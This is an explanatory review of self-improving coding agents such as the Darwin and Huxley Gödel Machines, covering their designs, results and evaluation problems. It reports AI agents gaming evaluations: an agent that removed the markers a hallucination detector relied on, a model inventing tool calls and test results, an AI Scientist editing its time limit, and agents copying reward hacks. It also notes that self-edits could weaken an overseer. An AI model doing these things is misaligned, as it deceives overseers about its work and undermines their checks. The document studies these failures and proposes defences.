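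That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the starting logic has no rules about provability and so could hardly prove anything about its own consistency. The program also takes only one such step and handles only statements built from "if…then" and a few basic symbols. But it does show how the arrangement works, with the extended logic proving the previous one consistent and Lean verifying the extension.

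Lean cannot prove its own soundness either, so people have to trust it on other grounds. The obstacle remains, but the system no longer needs to overcome it. In return, the system cannot change the checker, and it can never adopt a rule whose soundness the checker's logic cannot prove. In Amin's demonstration the program can also change a gate's criteria, but only through another gate one level up. The proof checker behind the gates still has to stay fixed, because a changed checker would again need someone to vouch for it. The gates also do not constrain a successor that the system builds on a computer without them.

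## The Darwin Gödel Machine: rewriting on benchmark evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own scaffold, uses tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and the results guide later edits. Zhang and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, published it in May 2025 and revised the paper in March 2026. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot be proved beneficial in practice, partly because the effect of an edit depends on the model's training.

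Earlier systems had already dropped the Gödel machine's requirement to prove that a rewrite would help. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP, 2023), a program used a language model to improve code, including its own, on small algorithmic problems. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS, 2024), a fixed agent wrote new agents but never changed itself. The Gödel Agent (2024) rewrote small parts of its own code while it ran, and its developers tested it on language understanding and mathematics. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison point out in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) that neither STOP nor the Gödel Agent was a full coding agent that could take on any software task.

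### One round of the loop

A run starts with one simple agent. It consists of a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench experiments, and two tools. One runs shell commands, and the other can display a file or overwrite the whole of it. The system then goes through 80 iterations, each of which produces one new agent:

1. A fixed rule draws a parent from the archive of earlier versions.
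2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, together with the failed patch, the benchmark's private tests and their results. It lists possible improvements, chooses one and writes it up like an issue on a software project.
3. The parent gets this issue as an ordinary coding task, with its own code as the project. The edited copy is the child.
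4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. Otherwise the system discards it.

The staged tests save money, since running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. Running one on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, costs about $5 with OpenAI's cheaper model o3-mini, and testing on Polyglot stops at the 50-task stage.

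Under step 5, a child that scores worse than its parent still enters the archive if it works. The score affects how often the system builds on an agent and which agent it returns at the end, but it does not filter out bad edits.

In the experiments, o1 analyzes each parent's test logs, although the paper describes the parent as analyzing its own. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they had, and they see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose itself. The prompt instructs o1 to suggest improvements that would help on any project, but o1 also sees the private tests, so it could suggest an edit that hard-codes the answers. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and edits and found no such case. The prompt also includes the text of the benchmark tasks, so a poisoned benchmark could influence the edits.

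### Choosing a parent

Suppose agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ children that can edit code. The rule gives it a weight $w_i$ and draws it with probability $p_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The left factor rises with the agent's score, most steeply around 50%. The right factor falls with each working child the agent has, so the rule is less likely to select agents it has already used many times.

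For example, an archive might hold two agents with no children: A, which solves 50% of its tasks, and B, which solves 30%. A's weight is 0.5 and B's is $1/(1 + e^2)$, or about 0.119, so the rule picks A 81% of the time. Once A has four working children, its weight drops to 0.1, and the rule picks B 54% of the time.

Every agent in the archive has some chance of becoming a parent unless it has a perfect score, so the search can continue from a version that scored lower than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, the chain of edits that led to the best agent included two such versions.

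### What the agents can and cannot edit

The agents can rewrite their tools, their prompts and their workflow (the order of steps the model follows in a task). They cannot change the model's weights, the benchmark, the archive rules, parent selection or the diagnosis step, which uses o1. They run in isolated containers with time limits and restricted web access, and the archive records every edit. Even so, Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a separate experiment in which an agent gamed its evaluation.

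### Results and ablations

Over 80 iterations, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised the share of SWE-bench tasks it solved from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, the best open-source agent with checked results at the time, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. The search roughly matched this human-designed agent in about two weeks, at a cost of about $22,000.

On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Such a gap between the final scores is normal when a search picks its winner by the score on a small set of tasks.

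Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it removed or simplified.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one poor edit hindered all the later ones, and the Polyglot score did not rise. When the original agent did all the editing, the scores improved early and then leveled off.

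Chance probably does not explain the differences between versions on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for SWE-bench. The comparison also controls for the number of iterations but not for cost. On SWE-bench, a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system.

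### Whether the edits carry over

On SWE-bench, the edits mostly kept their benefit when the team switched models. If they had suited only one model or one set of tasks, the benefit should have disappeared elsewhere. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%.

The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot helped other models much less. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three tasks out of 225 in each case. Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence of generality too, but gains this small could easily be noise.

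Transfer between benchmarks was similarly uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, twice the original agent's share. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original.

### Two of the discovered edits

Six edits lead from the original agent to the best one on SWE-bench. Two of them rebuilt the file editor. The original agent could change a line only by writing out the entire file again, which is slow and can cause accidental changes. One edit let the agent view a chosen range of lines. The next replaced overwriting with a command that swaps one piece of text for another. The command fails if the old text is missing or occurs more than once, so the agent cannot change the wrong place without noticing.

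Another edit made the agent check its patch before submitting it. If the patch is empty or changes only test files, the agent starts again, with up to three attempts in total. The code treats a file as a test file if its path begins with "tests/" or "test_" or ends with "_test.py". It would therefore miss a file such as "package/tests/test_x.py" and accept a patch that changed nothing else. The 60 tasks on which every promising agent was tested were unlikely to expose this flaw, because they all come from Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level folder named "tests". The rule is sensible, but it fits the benchmark more closely than it should have under the instructions given to o1.

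Later edits made the agent write up to three patches for each task, run the project's existing tests on each and ask a model to choose between the best ones. Some of the gain therefore comes from spending more computation on each task, which improves the agent's results without making any single attempt better.

### Does a better coder make a better self-editor?

Self-editing is a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. The method depends on this assumption because the system never measures self-improvement directly.

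Some evidence supports the assumption that agents with higher benchmark scores are better editors. The full system outperformed the version in which the original agent did all the editing, and its edits produced working agents more often. But this shows only that the evolved agents, taken together, were better editors than the original, not that the score identifies the best editors among them.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested whether an agent's benchmark score predicts how well its descendants will do. After each run, they compared the score used to choose each parent with the best score any of its descendants reached. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot. These correlations explain about 8% and 15% of the variation. This fits the earlier re-analysis of the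 Darwin Gödel Machine's runs, which found no sign that higher-scoring agents made edits with larger gains. Self-editing ability seems to grow during a run, but the benchmark score is a poor guide to which agents have it.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns and colleagues published their Self-Improving Coding Agent in April 2025, a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their agent starts from a more elaborate scaffold with several sub-agents. In each iteration, the best agent so far reads the archive of earlier versions and results, then proposes an improvement and implements it, without a separate diagnosis model. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, the share of 50 random SWE-bench Verified tasks the agent solved rose from 17% to 53%. The score fluctuated, falling from 44% to 27% in one iteration and rising to 53% in the next.

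"Best" here means the highest utility, which combines the benchmark score with cost and time:

$$U = 0.5\,p_{score} + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{cost}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p_{time}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right)$$

The formula halves the utility if the agent runs out of time. An agent that solves half its tasks at $5 and 240 seconds each gets 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.05, or 0.425. An agent that immediately gave up on every task would spend almost nothing and get about 0.5. The agents in the run were cheap and quick enough to avoid this problem, but a search using this formula with slower agents could favor one that does no work.

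The scaffold also contains an overseer, a language model that checks the running agent every 30 seconds and can send it a message or cancel its work. Robeyns and colleagues note that self-improvement could also change the oversight mechanisms. An edit could therefore have weakened the overseer, and the utility formula would have penalized this only if it lowered the score, raised the cost or slowed the agent.

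The system hardly improved on mathematics and science questions. Its reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two question sets by itself, while the complete agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude reasoning aids in the scaffold interrupted the model's chain of thought.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues, chooses which agent to edit using the record of the agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants) instead of the agent's own score. The record is the fraction of attempted tasks that the clade passed. Suppose agent A passed 3 of 10 tasks and its descendants passed 27 of 40, while agent B passed 6 of 10 and its descendants passed 9 of 40. B has the better score, but A's clade passed 60% of its tasks and B's only 30%, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually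 edit A.

The system chooses which agent to edit by Thompson sampling, so it does not always pick the one whose clade has the highest pass rate. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centered near the clade's pass rate, then edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when there are fewer results, so agents with little evidence still have a chance of being chosen.

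The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop an agent that keeps failing and run the next test on a more promising one. The Darwin Gödel Machine puts each working child through a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the first nine.

With the same starting agent, the same models and up to 800 task attempts each, the three designs reached these scores:

| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
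|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

On SWE-bench, each system's score differs from the next by two tasks, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent got stuck in repeated errors after 360 attempts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's savings in computing time are clearer. It used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 1,231 and 2,385 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%.

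Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's future could do what a Gödel machine would do. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that the system can repeat every test under the same conditions, that finding proofs takes no resources, and that each edit uses one unit of a fixed budget. Schmidhuber's machine had none of these advantages, since it runs only once and its proof search uses up part of its lifetime. The real system can also only estimate each clade's future. The theorem gives a reason for looking at descendants, but the Gödel machine's guarantee does not carry over to the real system.

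### The Mendel Gödel Machine: better evidence for each edit

The systems described so far usually base an edit on one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but gives the editor more attempts to compare. In some edits, the agent sees its own attempts at two different tasks and looks for a weakness that appears in both. In others, it sees how an agent from another branch handled a task that it failed. It works out what the other agent did better and adapts that to its own code, without copying the other agent's code.

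Comparing failed tasks helps because it narrows down the possible causes. Suppose one failed task required finding the right file, editing it and running the tests, and another required editing, running the tests and reading documentation. If the same defect caused both failures, it must lie in editing or running the tests. Liu and colleagues prove that comparison helps in a simplified model where an agent is a string of correct and incorrect features. Their simulations also show faster progress, but they chose the size of the diagnostic advantage, so the simulations do not test whether real agents have it.

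In experiments with real agents, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 200 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel version raised it to 78.3%. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the starting agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley version 77.9% and the Mendel version 93.2%. The Mendel version scored 74.6% without the comparisons between branches and 79.7% without the comparisons between tasks.

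The agents that had evolved on Polyglot then attempted tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The Mendel agent solved 26.7%, the starting agent 16.7% and the Huxley agent 13.3%. The Huxley agent's edits had therefore made it slightly worse at a different kind of work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of these experiments limited the number of independent runs.

### Gains on tasks the search never used

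Evolved agents usually look best on the tasks used to select them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) measured the gains on separate tasks and repeated every search twelve times. The starting scaffold was a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once.

| Model and benchmark | Starting scaffold | Best of 96 trial edits | Huxley-style selection | Scoring edits before testing |
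|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

Selecting parents by their clades gained 3.7 to 6.6 points over the starting scaffold, far less than the 30-point gains in the earlier papers. Trying 96 edits, none more than two steps from the start, and keeping the best one achieved roughly 40% to 70% of the gain from clade-based selection.

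The last column shows the method that Darzi and colleagues propose. A new child has no test results yet, so the Huxley rule has no data on it. Their method predicts the child's score before any test, using its parent's score and a numerical summary of the diff. It had the highest average in all four settings, although its lead over Huxley-style selection was small. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the lead was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7.

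### Hyperagents: editing the way edits happen

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses o1 to find improvements, with a fixed prompt that is specific to coding. This limits the system outside programming. An agent that gets better at judging research papers, for example, does not thereby get better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues (a team that overlaps with the Darwin Gödel Machine's) put the improvement procedure inside the editable program. A hyperagent consists of a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the code of both. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier results and the number of iterations left, and chooses what to change. The archive works as before, and parent selection also stays fixed, except in a preliminary experiment that let the agents change it.

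This freedom brought no advantage on coding. The hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, similar to the original system's 30.7%. They did better in two other domains: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. On separate test tasks, the original system's median score was 0 in both domains, while the hyperagents reached 0.71 on paper review and 0.372 on robot rewards.

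The gain on paper review looks larger than it is because the first agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no predictions right, and an existing reviewer agent scored 0.63. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the original system's prompt by hand for each domain, it scored 0.59 and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over that version was not statistically significant. The hyperagents therefore did about as well as a system that had human help.

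A further experiment tested whether the improvement procedure itself had improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robot rewards, froze their meta agents and had them build agents for grading mathematics solutions, a new domain. After 50 iterations, the best of these agents scored 0.63, compared with 0 when the original meta agent did the building. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.62 and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.10, so nearly all the benefit came from the better editing procedure. The advantage shrank in runs of 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing. These reached 0.64 from the evolved start and 0.61 from scratch, a difference that chance could explain.

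Some of the hyperagents wrote code to track scores across versions and to store notes for later versions. In one run, a hyperagent wrote that version 66 accepted 94% of papers because of an over-correction one version earlier. Such notes could help an auditor understand why an edit was made. But the hyperagents can edit the code that writes the notes, like the rest of their code, so a later version could stop keeping them or keep them badly. Zhang and colleagues also log every prompt, output, diff and result, and have published the logs.

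Another successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, moves part of the evaluation into the evolving system. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a reviewer agent gives early feedback on each Polyglot task and evolves together with the coding agent during the run. The full benchmark still follows.

### Scores in late 2026

By 2026, self-improving systems scored much higher on SWE-bench Verified than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0%. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from August, lists 71.0% for a system whose agents share experience as a group, 75.4% for one that builds tools while it works, and 77.8% for one that learns from a project's past changes. Much of the rise comes from better models. The Mendel Gödel Machine's starting agent solved 68.3% of its 60 tasks before making any edits. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the Mendel scaffold reached 96.9% with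 DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

SWE-bench Verified has lost its value as a measure. Zhang and colleagues already thought it likely that models had seen the benchmark in training. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws make leaderboards misleading, and they also distort the search in a self-modifying agent, where the score decides which versions reproduce. The score reveals little about the scaffold when the model remembers the fix, and tests that reject correct patches make the search select against agents that write them.

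Wang and colleagues therefore also tested their best agent on SWE-bench-Live Lite, which uses more recent tasks. Using GPT-5.1 Codex mini, it solved 27.0% of them, ahead of the previous best of 24.7% but less than half of the 61.4% the same design had reached on SWE-bench Verified. The two scores come from different models and the newer tasks may be harder, so the gap does not measure how much memorization raised the older scores.

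## How a Darwin Gödel Machine run gamed its evaluation

The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding scores came from running a benchmark's tests on each agent's patches. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its own agents and scored them using information that their own code supplied. One agent got a perfect score by removing that information. This is objective hacking, or raising a score without doing what it was meant to measure.

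### Tool calls that never happened

The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. It tended to do this when its input had grown very long and contained all the earlier tool calls and their outputs. In one example, no test had run, but the model wrote a command for testing part of Django, a web framework, and a report that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds. It also explained why such a short time was to be expected. According to Sakana AI, the invented log became part of the model's later input, so the agent went on to treat its patch as tested.

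Zhang and colleagues built a detector for these fake tool calls. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its scaffold wrote special markers into the log next to the tool's name, input and result. A model that imitated the log would tend to copy the markers too. The detector searched the model's own text for markers, which should never appear there, and treated any it found as evidence of a fake.

Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It earned one point on a task if the detector found no fake calls, and then a second point if the model used tools in all of its calls. Without the second point, an agent that never used a tool could have got full marks. The final score, from 0 to 2, was the average over the three tasks. Zhang and colleagues thought three tasks were enough, because a model that fakes tool calls on one task is likely to do so on others. They hid the detector's code during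 self-modification and told the agents not to change the markers.

### Two high-scoring agents

After 150 iterations, the two best agents in the archive were node 96, which scored 1.67, and node 114, which scored a perfect 2.0.

Node 96 had earned five of the six points. The edits leading to it first improved the log of tool calls so that the agent could better recognize fakes. Later edits tried various ways of handling them, such as deleting an invented result from the model's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count node 96 as a real but partial solution. Deleting the fakes stops the agent from relying on them, but the model still produces them. Deleting them could also hide them from a detector that reads the text afterwards, so even this repair is close to an edit that games the score.

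Node 114 needed only two edits to reach its perfect score. Zhang and colleagues found that it had not solved the problem.

### The edit that removed the markers

The second of those edits changed two places in the function that runs the conversation with the model. The old code logged each real tool call as three entries, for the tool's name, input and result, each with its own marker. The new code puts all three items in one entry with an ordinary label, "tool_invocation". The old code also logged the model's reply to the tool's result under a fourth marker, which the new code replaces with another ordinary label, "tool_response".

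The agent explained the change in a comment, "Use structured format instead of text markers". The comment is accurate, since the log keeps the same information in a tidier form. But the changed lines do not show that a separate program was looking for the markers, so a reader who did not know about this detector could take the edit for routine cleanup. Sakana AI reports that agents removed the markers in some cases, and that the team caught this quickly because the archive records every edit.

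The score rose because the detector reported no fake tool calls when it found no markers. Under the old code, the model saw markers beside its earlier tool calls and copied them when it invented a new call. After the edit, it had no markers to copy, so it could make up an entire test run and the detector would find nothing. That accounts for the first point on each task, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain how node 114 also earned the second.

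### Why hiding the detector was not enough

The detector was out of the agents' reach, but the evaluation also relied on a few lines in the agents' own scaffold to produce the markers, and the agents could rewrite those lines. The main coding runs did not have this weakness, because the benchmark's tests run the finished patch and do not depend on what the agent logs.

The scoring rule also could not distinguish an agent that had stopped hallucinating tool calls from one that had disabled the detector. It could have required a marker for every real tool call and given zero to any agent whose log had no markers. Zhang and colleagues stated this requirement only as a natural-language instruction, although it is precise enough to be a property that an edit must provably preserve.

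It is unclear whether the model intended to cheat. It disregarded an explicit instruction, but the edit may have been only an attempt to clean up the log. The search rewards an edit that breaks the measurement whether the agent made it by accident or on purpose, and such accidents become more likely over 150 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues report, however, that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could read the detector's code, though they give no figures. Hiding the code did not prevent the hacking, because the agents could still see the markers in the scaffold and the instruction to leave them alone showed that they were important.

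### Earlier cases

Douglas Lenat encountered the same problem more than forty years ago. His program EURISKO gave each rule a worth of up to 1,000, based partly on the discoveries it had led to. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes a rule written by the program that quickly reached 999. Whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

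EURISKO also found loopholes when Lenat wanted it to. It designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules cut a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Lenat acknowledged that most of its findings were about the game's rules and had little to do with real ships.

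Sakana AI's AI Scientist runs its own machine-learning experiments. In 2024, its developers reported that when experiments took too long, it tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### Evidence from 2026

Agents that improve code over many rounds often raise only the score they can see. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) compared those visible scores with results on separate, more realistic tasks. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, the visible score improved but the realistic result did not. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contest problems, the figure was 46.8%. Some of these cases may not be gaming, since a kernel can run fast in isolation but slowly inside a larger program.

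Agents also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to report tasks they could not complete as specified. Only 7% of agents that worked alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

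Agents that read one sentence saying that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests cheated in 30 of 68 cases, even without an example to copy. Agents that did not get the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that gaming was more frequent when the agents could read the detector.

Vaid's agents did not modify themselves. Most used GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results depend on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. But the shared record in these experiments resembles an archive that shows an agent earlier versions and their scores, like the one in the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Later agents could learn a successful hack from such an archive. Earlier accepted cheats had a much weaker effect when a new agent inherited only written notes. It cheated on a new problem in 39% of cases if its predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and in 32% if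 not.

The main Darwin Gödel Machine runs may contain questionable edits too. Sakana AI's own review found only changes aimed at better coding. But in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna examined the published edits and flagged at least one integrity problem in 63.1% of the iterations. About 30% of the flagged problems were in code that records versions and results, the kind of code that node 114's edit changed.

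These figures do not measure how often agents gamed their scores. The audit's definition of tampering includes edits that make a record inaccurate or incomplete, even if they don't raise the score. The auditing model also wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits the team planted to test it. If that rate held for real edits, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm.

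### Keeping the evaluator's inputs out of reach

Lenat protected part of his program's code from the program's own rules. To stop an edit like node 114's, the same protection would have to cover the evidence the evaluator reads. The agent's container could record every command the agent executes, and the detector could compare that record with the model's text. An invented test run would then show up as a command in the text with no matching entry in the record, whatever the agent wrote in its own log.

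This works only for events observable from outside the agent. The container can record that a test ran, but not whether the agent summarized the results fairly.

### Hidden final tests

Another remedy is to let an agent work toward one score and judge it by another. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, did this in AIDE², a system that rewrites the scaffold of an agent for machine-learning research. The agent sees a public score while it works on a task, then submits one solution, which the system grades on private data. The system keeps a rewrite only if the average private grade beats the best so far, so a trick that raises only the public score won't get a rewrite kept.

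In an eight-day run, the system accepted 7 of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company Weco AI had developed by hand over two years scored 0.749.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested how often the agents gamed a score on a type of task that had not been used in the selection. Each agent wrote GPU kernels to do well on an isolated speed test, and the team put the kernels into neural network training loops to see how much of the gain remained. The first agent gamed the speed test in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and the hand-built agent in 39%. The final agent gamed the test in nine fewer cases than the first agent and three fewer than the hand-built one.

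The private grades may not have caused this improvement. The comparison is between versions from a single run, not between runs with and without private grades, and Srikanth and colleagues cannot tell which rewrites were responsible. The final agent's scaffold also includes a reminder, in every prompt for writing code, that a private test will score the solution, and that reminder alone could have reduced gaming.

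Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use. The agent that proposes the rewrites sees the private grades of all earlier versions, so over many rounds the search can adapt to the private data. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, where it matched or beat the hand-built agent.

The separation was also incomplete. One task's private scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and an accepted version of the agent contained a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair, and it seems to have been sensible. But it means that the agent's code could affect how the private script ran, and another patch might have used the same access to inflate the grade.

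### Evaluators that change along with the agents

A long search has many chances to find the blind spots of an evaluator that never changes, but one that changes freely may become easier to satisfy, and its scores from different rounds can't be compared. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by dividing the search into periods called epochs. Within an epoch, one AI evaluator stays fixed and grades all the agents. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human decisions on research papers.

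At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it scores higher on those examples. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. Suppose $Q(e)$ is evaluator $e$'s true score on the examples, and the system's estimate of each evaluator's score is off by at most $\eta$. The replacement then satisfies

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta.$$

If the estimates are accurate to within 2 points, the new evaluator can be at most 4 points worse than the old one. This guarantee applies only to what the examples test.

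On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, a coding agent from this system solved 82.1% of the tasks kept out of the search, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator. These scores show better coding but do not measure resistance to gaming.

The experiments on research papers come closer to that. An AI reviewer that evolved under a fixed evaluation accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. A paper-writing agent judged by such a reviewer could raise its score by exploiting the reviewer's leniency instead of writing better papers. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded the next reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates. It agreed with 80% of the known decisions, though the lenient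 reviewer was more accurate. The penalty is crude because it also applies when a reviewer accepts a good paper from the collection.

The writing agents also improved, at least according to AI reviewers. A panel of four accepted an average of 40.5% of the best writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for the writer from the fixed-evaluator search. The strictest reviewer accepted 5% and the most lenient 86%, and one of the four came from the Red Queen system itself. No human reviewers saw the papers, so the writer may have become better at writing research papers or only better at getting AI reviewers to accept them.

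A changing evaluator might not have caught node 114. If the labeled examples had contained only logs with markers, a rival evaluator that searched for markers would have scored well while still missing invented tool calls that lacked them. The examples would have had to include such calls, which somebody would first have had to recognize as fake.

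## Separating real improvements from lucky scores

A search can keep useless edits even if no agent games the evaluator. Benchmark scores vary by chance, so a system that keeps the highest-scoring of many versions tends to keep one that scored well by luck.

### The best of eighty equal agents

Suppose a run produces 80 agents, none better than the others. Each has a 40% chance of solving any given task and attempts 50 tasks. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is

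$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{50}} \approx 0.069,$$

or about 7 percentage points. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.43 standard errors above the mean. The best agent should therefore score about 57%, although no edit improved anything. If each agent attempted 1,000 tasks, the best would score about 44%.

This calculation assumes that all the agents' successes are independent and that their scores are normally distributed. But real agents attempt the same tasks, and there may be some tasks that nearly all of them solve and others that nearly all of them fail. If every agent solved the same 15 of the 50 tasks, none solved another 25, and each agent had a 50% chance of solving each of the other 10, the average would still be 40%, but the best of 80 agents would score only about 47%.

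By the same calculation, the best of 80 copies of the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent would score about 26% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its run. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the run's 38%, but luck probably explains part of the drop to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

Even when each child is compared only with its parent, it can score higher by luck. If both have a true solve rate of 40% and attempt 50 tasks each, the child scores higher about 46% of the time.

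### Fitting the agent to its tasks

Running the winning agent again exposes a lucky score but not overfitting, where the agent has become suited specifically to the test tasks. Overfitting becomes more likely when the system reads its failures on the same tasks in every round.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the scaffold-editing method of Lin and colleagues on an updated Terminal-Bench, using 45 tasks to guide the edits, 10 to choose a version and 34 for a final test. Across three models, the original and edited scaffolds both averaged 63.2% on the final test. That test had only 34 tasks, each run twice, so it could have missed a gain of several points.

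They also compared editing with trying again, without showing the agents any test results. On all 89 tasks, the original scaffold averaged 68.2% with one attempt. Five rounds of editing gave 67.4%, while making five attempts per task and letting the model pick its favorite gave 72.3%. Editing did help in long games, where the scaffold had to suit only the game at hand. With Claude Opus 4.8, it raised the average score on the ARC-AGI-3 games from 43.3 to 77.5.

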